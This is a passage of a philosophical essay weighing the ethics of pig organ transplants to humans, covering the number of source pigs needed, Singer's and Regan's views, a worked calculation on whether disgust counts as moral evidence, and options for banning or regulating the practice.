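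Johnson also worries that breeders will take organs from a pig one at a time, because a gene-edited animal is too expensive to waste. A pig can live with one kidney, and parts of its liver may grow back. This would kill fewer pigs but put each one through several operations and recoveries. Taking all the organs at once would kill more pigs but probably cause less suffering, so people who care mainly about suffering would choose a different rule from people who care mainly about killing.

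Besides the source pigs, researchers use sows to carry the cloned embryos and primates to test the organs. In one experiment that Eisenson and colleagues describe, nine baboons received pig kidneys, and four of those that survived beyond four months developed severe protein loss through the kidney. Stopping now can't undo past experiments, so someone deciding what to do next should count only the animals that future research and breeding will use.

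### How many pigs

Surgeons can give one pig's two kidneys to two people. In principle, the pig's heart and liver could go to two more if suitable patients were ready at the same time. The three American kidney trials planned or under way can enrol 133 patients in total, so they need between 67 and 133 source pigs.

Supplying everyone on the American kidney list once would take about 48,500 pigs. The actual number would be higher because some pigs would be unsuitable, and patients would need more kidneys if the transplanted ones failed. For comparison, *Do We Have The Right to Transplant Animal Parts?* cites a US Department of Agriculture figure of more than 142 million pigs sent to market in 1997, or about 2,900 for every pig the kidney list would need. Even if breeders had to raise ten pigs for each one they used, the transplants would add about a third of one percent to that total.

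Many people conclude that the transplants must be acceptable. The conservative bioethics writer Wesley J. Smith argues that if it is all right to eat pigs, people can "certainly use pig organs to save lives" (Smith 2024, in *Pig to human kidney transplant offers hope and an ethical solution*). Johnson replies that one use of an animal can't justify another. Killing enemy soldiers may be permissible in a just war, but that doesn't make it permissible to kill people for their organs.

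Johnson is right that the number of pigs killed for food doesn't justify killing more of them. But the comparison with war doesn't quite answer Smith. Soldiers kill to stop an attack, and that reason doesn't apply to killing for a kidney. People who kill pigs for bacon mostly do so because they like the taste. If that is a good enough reason, it is hard to see why keeping a person alive would be a worse one, unless source pigs suffer much more than farm pigs do. Smith's argument therefore works against people who eat pork with a clear conscience, but not against vegans, who deny that taste is a good enough reason.

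### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much difference revulsion could make to someone who is weighing all this up. The figures are invented.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that pig kidney transplants are wrong, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then takes into account that people recoil at them. If people are 1.2 times as likely to recoil when a practice is wrong as when it isn't, the odds become 1.2 to 4, or a probability of about 23%. If they are three times as likely, the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%.

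Let S be the good that the transplants do, after subtracting the suffering that everyone agrees the pigs undergo. Let W be the further moral cost if the transplants are wrong, on the same scale. With p as the probability that they are wrong, the expected moral cost is p times W, so she permits the transplants when

S > pW.

| How many times likelier the reaction is if the practice is wrong | Probability that it is wrong | She permits it if S is more than |
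|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 20% | 0.20W |
| 1.2 | 23% | 0.23W |
| 3 | 43% | 0.43W |

If W is 100, the weaker reaction raises the threshold for permitting the transplants from 20 to 23, so it changes her decision only if S, the good they do, lies between those values. If S is 50, she permits them with or without the revulsion, and if S is 10, she forbids them either way. The stronger reaction changes her decision if S is anywhere between 20 and 43, a range more than seven times as wide.

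If r is the ratio in the first column, the reaction can raise the probability by at most (√r − 1)/(√r + 1), whatever the starting probability. That is less than five percentage points for a ratio of 1.2 and about 27 for a ratio of 3. A defender of revulsion who wants it to affect policy therefore needs a ratio well above 1.2, which means showing that people seldom recoil at harmless medical practices. The early reactions to vaccination and IVF make that difficult.

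She also has to count calm reactions as evidence. Suppose the ratio is 1.2 because a typical person recoils at 60% of wrong practices and 50% of permissible ones. That person stays calm about 40% of the wrong ones and 50% of the permissible ones. If she learns that such a person is calm about pig kidney transplants, her probability that they are wrong should fall from 20% to about 17%.

How bad it would be to kill a pig for its kidneys, if it is wrong, matters more than how revolting people find the transplant. Someone who thinks the wrong would be a hundred times as bad as the transplants are good should forbid them if the probability that the killing is wrong is just over 1%. Someone who thinks the wrong would be smaller than the benefit should permit the transplants even if the killing is certainly wrong, which suggests that "wrong" was too strong a word for what they had in mind. Revulsion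 makes no difference in either case. Most serious disagreement about pig organs is about how much the pig matters, and disgust at the organ is a poor guide to that.

### Singer on equal interests

Peter Singer objects to how people usually weigh harms and benefits, though not to weighing them in principle. In a 1992 statement quoted in *Do We Have The Right to Transplant Animal Parts?*, he said that animals deserve "equal consideration of interests". He uses the term "speciesism" for discounting an interest because it belongs to an animal.

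This means that an hour of equally intense pain is as bad for a pig as for a patient, not that their lives are worth the same. Singer thinks death is different, because a person usually has plans that death would cut off. According to Dorf on Law's *Life Plan, Subject of a Life, or Sentience* (2016), the argument that death itself, as opposed to suffering, does not harm animals without such plans comes from Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975). If that argument is right, and pigs lack such plans, the main harm to a pig raised for its kidney lies in how it lived. Critics can reply that a pig that would have enjoyed another ten years loses those years whether or not it had planned them.

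On Singer's principles, much then depends on how the source pigs are kept. Suppose a pig spends several months bored in a bare pen, and its kidneys give two people a year each without dialysis. Even if the pig's boredom counted as much as a person's would, the two patients would probably gain more than the pig lost. That would favour the transplants if no less harmful treatment worked as well. It would not justify making the pen barer than necessary or taking organs one at a time to save money.

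Singer adds a test that most supporters of pig organs would find uncomfortable. In *Animal Liberation* he asks whether experimenters would be willing to perform the same experiment on an orphaned human infant with severe and irreversible brain damage, whose mental abilities were no greater than the animal's. If a surgeon would use the pig but never the infant, Singer thinks the surgeon is favouring humans merely for being human. Many people will feel revulsion at using the infant and take that as their answer. Singer, who distrusts such intuitions, would ask them for a reason. They might say that every human being belongs to a community whose members have promised to protect one another, or that a hospital willing to use the infant would soon use others. Either might be a good enough reason to treat the infant differently, however disgusting or not the idea is.

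### Why Regan rejects the sum

The American philosopher Tom Regan thought the whole calculation was a mistake. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, first published in 1983, Regan (2004) holds that some animals have inherent value. They are "subjects of a life", with perceptions, memories, desires and a welfare of their own. He argues that such animals have a right not to be treated as mere resources for others, and that no total of benefits can override this right.

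A familiar case explains the appeal of this view. A surgeon could save five patients by killing one healthy visitor and sharing out the organs. Nearly everyone thinks this would be wrong, and would still think so if there were six patients. The visitor's right rules out weighing the visitor's life against the patients' lives. Regan asks why a pig, which also has a life that matters to it, should be any different. If someone answers that pigs can't reason or make promises, he points out that babies can't either, but still have rights.

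Regan drew the line at mentally normal mammals aged one year or more to avoid arguing about borderline cases, and he gave younger ones the benefit of the doubt. This matters for transplants because a source pig may be less than a year old when it dies.

One of Regan's own examples seems to count against him. Four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Regan says it should be the dog, because the dog would lose less by dying than any of the people would, and he would say the same if the choice were between the people and a million dogs. A supporter of pig organs could reply that patients with failing kidneys are in the same position as the people in the lifeboat. Regan's answer is that the dog was already in danger, whereas a healthy pig is not. Breeders bring the pig into existence and put it in danger to save someone else. This seems to be a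 real difference, and people already rely on it when they refuse to kill the visitor in the hospital.

The rights view is harder to apply for somebody who is unsure of it. The person in the worked example, who thinks there is a 20% chance that pigs have Regan's rights, would have to choose a number for W, and Regan would say that no number is right. Making W infinite doesn't help, because then even the slightest belief in animal rights would rule out the transplants, along with pork, leather and every experiment on a mouse. It would also make it impossible to act if there were even a small chance that patients had an equally absolute right to treatment. So a person who is unsure about rights may have to use a large but finite W, and accept that a convinced rights theorist would think this misunderstands rights.

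Animals Voice's *Animal Nations* illustrates the rights view with Goobers, the baboon whose heart surgeons transplanted into Baby Fae. The essay objects that Goobers has become "an all but anonymous part of medical history." It adds that when scientists talk of "improving" farm animals, nobody asks how the animals benefit. Gene-edited pigs are "improved" in the same sense, since the edits protect the patient and none is for the pig's benefit.

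### Objections to the farm

Some writers accept that killing an animal to save a person could be right but still worry about setting up an industry to do it. NUS Medicine's *How do we justify using animals as organ donors for humans* argues that if sacrificing animals for humans is ever justified, it is to save an identifiable human life, as with David Bennett, who was certain to die of heart disease. That argument is stronger for hearts than for kidneys, because kidney patients can usually stay alive on dialysis. Unfortunately, pig hearts have so far worked for much less time than pig kidneys.

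Nelson (1992), in *Transplantation Through a Glass Darkly*, rejected "maintaining colonies of animals at the ready for transplantation on demand." Thirty years later, after Bennett's operation, The New Republic complained that bioethicists had rushed to defend the transplant but were silent about creating a new kind of animal farming. The complaint is fair, because a single operation uses one pig for one person whose need is obvious. Once hospitals and patients depend on a steady supply, breeders will raise pigs for people who haven't yet fallen ill, and it will be much harder to stop if the pigs turn out to suffer more than people thought. This is a reason to set welfare rules before the industry is large.

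### A Kass-style view of pig organs

Kass accepted heart valves from pigs, and he thought that saving lives outweighed his repugnance at using the bodies of the dead. A Kass-style opponent of pig organs would have to be stricter than he was, arguing that surgeons must rebut the revulsion and that pointing to a longer waiting list doesn't do so.

In the worked example, putting the burden of proof on surgeons amounts to starting with a high probability of wrongdoing, or requiring S to exceed pW by a wide margin. Either choice needs a defence, because patients die or spend years on dialysis while transplants are delayed. Someone who says "forbid it until we are sure" treats those harms as a neutral starting point, although the decision is partly about whether to prevent them.

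A person who shares Kass's concern for human dignity could easily reach the opposite conclusion. Smith supports the transplants because he believes that humans have a higher moral value than animals. Given proper consent, his only serious ethical objection is the risk of a pig virus. He adds that ending the organ shortage would help preserve morality in medicine, probably referring to the pressure the shortage puts on rules about human donors.

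Kass felt that pressure too. He opposed paying people for their organs and found schemes like Pittsburgh's repugnant. If pig kidneys worked well, hospitals would have less reason to turn to either. So someone who takes repugnance seriously has to compare revulsion at a pig's kidney with revulsion at a market in poor people's kidneys, and it isn't obvious that the pig's kidney is the one to reject.

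### Disgust as a harm to the recipient

Disgust can matter even if it isn't evidence of anything. A patient who shudders every time she thinks about her transplanted kidney is worse off than one who doesn't, and this loss should be included when weighing the transplant's effect on suffering. Suppose that being free of dialysis improves her life by 10 points a year and her disgust reduces that gain by 3. The transplant then leaves her 7 points better off. If her disgust takes away 12 points instead, she is better off on dialysis. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the transplant is wrong.

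NHSEB notes that recipients of human organs often report "altered subjectivity", such as changes in appetite or a general unease about the foreign organ, and that doctors sometimes dismiss these reports. It would be a mistake to dismiss similar reports from recipients of pig organs, as doctors may be tempted to do if they are confident that a kidney can't carry a personality. A patient can be wrong about what the kidney is doing to her and still be miserable. If she is unhappy enough to neglect the drugs that prevent rejection, she may lose the kidney.

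Doctors can reduce this kind of harm by asking patients before the operation how they feel about the organ and introducing them to someone who has already received one. Talking to a psychiatrist made one of Youngner's patients less troubled by nightmares about her donor.

Most people who can't bear the idea of a pig kidney will refuse one and stay on dialysis, so the disgust that recipients feel is only part of the harm disgust does. Those who refuse could still benefit from other people's choices. If 80 out of 100 patients accepted pig kidneys and left the queue for human ones, the other 20 would wait a much shorter time. This works only if the pig kidneys last. Recipients like Falco currently hope to get a human kidney later, which would put them back in the same queue.

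Strangers feel disgust as well, and a strict utilitarian might want to count it. Suppose thirty million people felt a minute of disgust each year on hearing about the transplants. That comes to about 57 years of mild disgust annually, while people on the American kidney list spend about 97,000 years waiting, so including the disgust doesn't change the result for pig kidneys. Many philosophers would leave it out altogether, because if onlookers' distress at other people's private choices counted, the majority in 1958 could have used its discomfort as an argument against interracial marriage.

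### Refusing, not paying and forbidding

A patient who finds a pig's kidney revolting can refuse it for that reason alone, just as she could refuse an operation because she hated the thought of the scar. She doesn't need to show that the transplant is wrong. She can also, without contradiction, want other people to be able to have one, as did 28% of the British respondents who would refuse a pig's organ themselves.

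A mother's disgust is a reason to refuse a pig's kidney for herself, but hardly a reason to refuse one for her baby, who won't feel that disgust. Johnson gives a better reason for parents to hesitate. A child with a pig's organ might face lifelong monitoring and perhaps limits on travel, work and having children, and could never withdraw from a commitment her parents had made for her.

A government that declines to pay for the transplants needs reasons it can give the patients who lose out. Cost may be one. America's Medicare programme spent $55.3 billion on people with kidney failure in 2023, according to *Research Progress and Critical Challenges of Bioartificial Kidneys in Renal Replacement Therapy*. Lentine and colleagues call transplantation the most cost-effective treatment, but they are describing human kidneys that last for years. A pig's kidney that failed after nine months could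 be poor value. Taxpayers' disgust is a much weaker reason, because people already pay taxes for operations they would hate to watch. And if the government refuses to pay while leaving the transplants legal, rich patients can still buy them. Berendes, writing from a Catholic perspective, warns that a market in pig organs could worsen existing injustices as well as relieve them.

A ban would stop even a patient who wants the kidney, feels no disgust and can pay. Animal advocates have called for one. An opinion article in Euronews (2022) uses the word "Frankenscience", which invites disgust, but it argues that the experiments cause suffering, treat animals as disposable and endanger public health. If those arguments are sound, they support a ban without any appeal to disgust.

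Defenders of choice sometimes answer that people who dislike pig organs can decline them. That answers someone whose only objection is disgust, but it doesn't answer Regan's objection about the pig's rights. Few people would legalize dog fighting on the grounds that those who dislike it can stay at home, because the objection is about what happens to the dogs. If breeders violate a pig's rights by killing it for its kidneys, the patient's consent doesn't settle the matter, because neither the pig nor the strangers who might catch a virus from the transplant can refuse.

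Banning the transplants in one country might also move them to another. Johnson fears "xenotourism", in which patients travel to places with lax rules and come home without telling anyone, so nobody monitors them for infection. The pigs in such places might be worse off too. Supporters of a ban have to take these risks into account, but the risks don't settle the question, since a country can forbid a serious wrong even if its citizens can commit it abroad.

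Governments can also allow the transplants with conditions. Al-Haboubi and colleagues found that British support for them depended on an independent regulator closely overseeing safety and animal welfare. Such a regulator could require breeders to house pigs in groups, forbid them to take organs from a pig one at a time, and limit the transplants to patients who are unlikely to get a human organ in time. These rules would largely satisfy people who think a pig's suffering matters but its death can be justified. Regan would still object, because the pig dies for somebody else's benefit.
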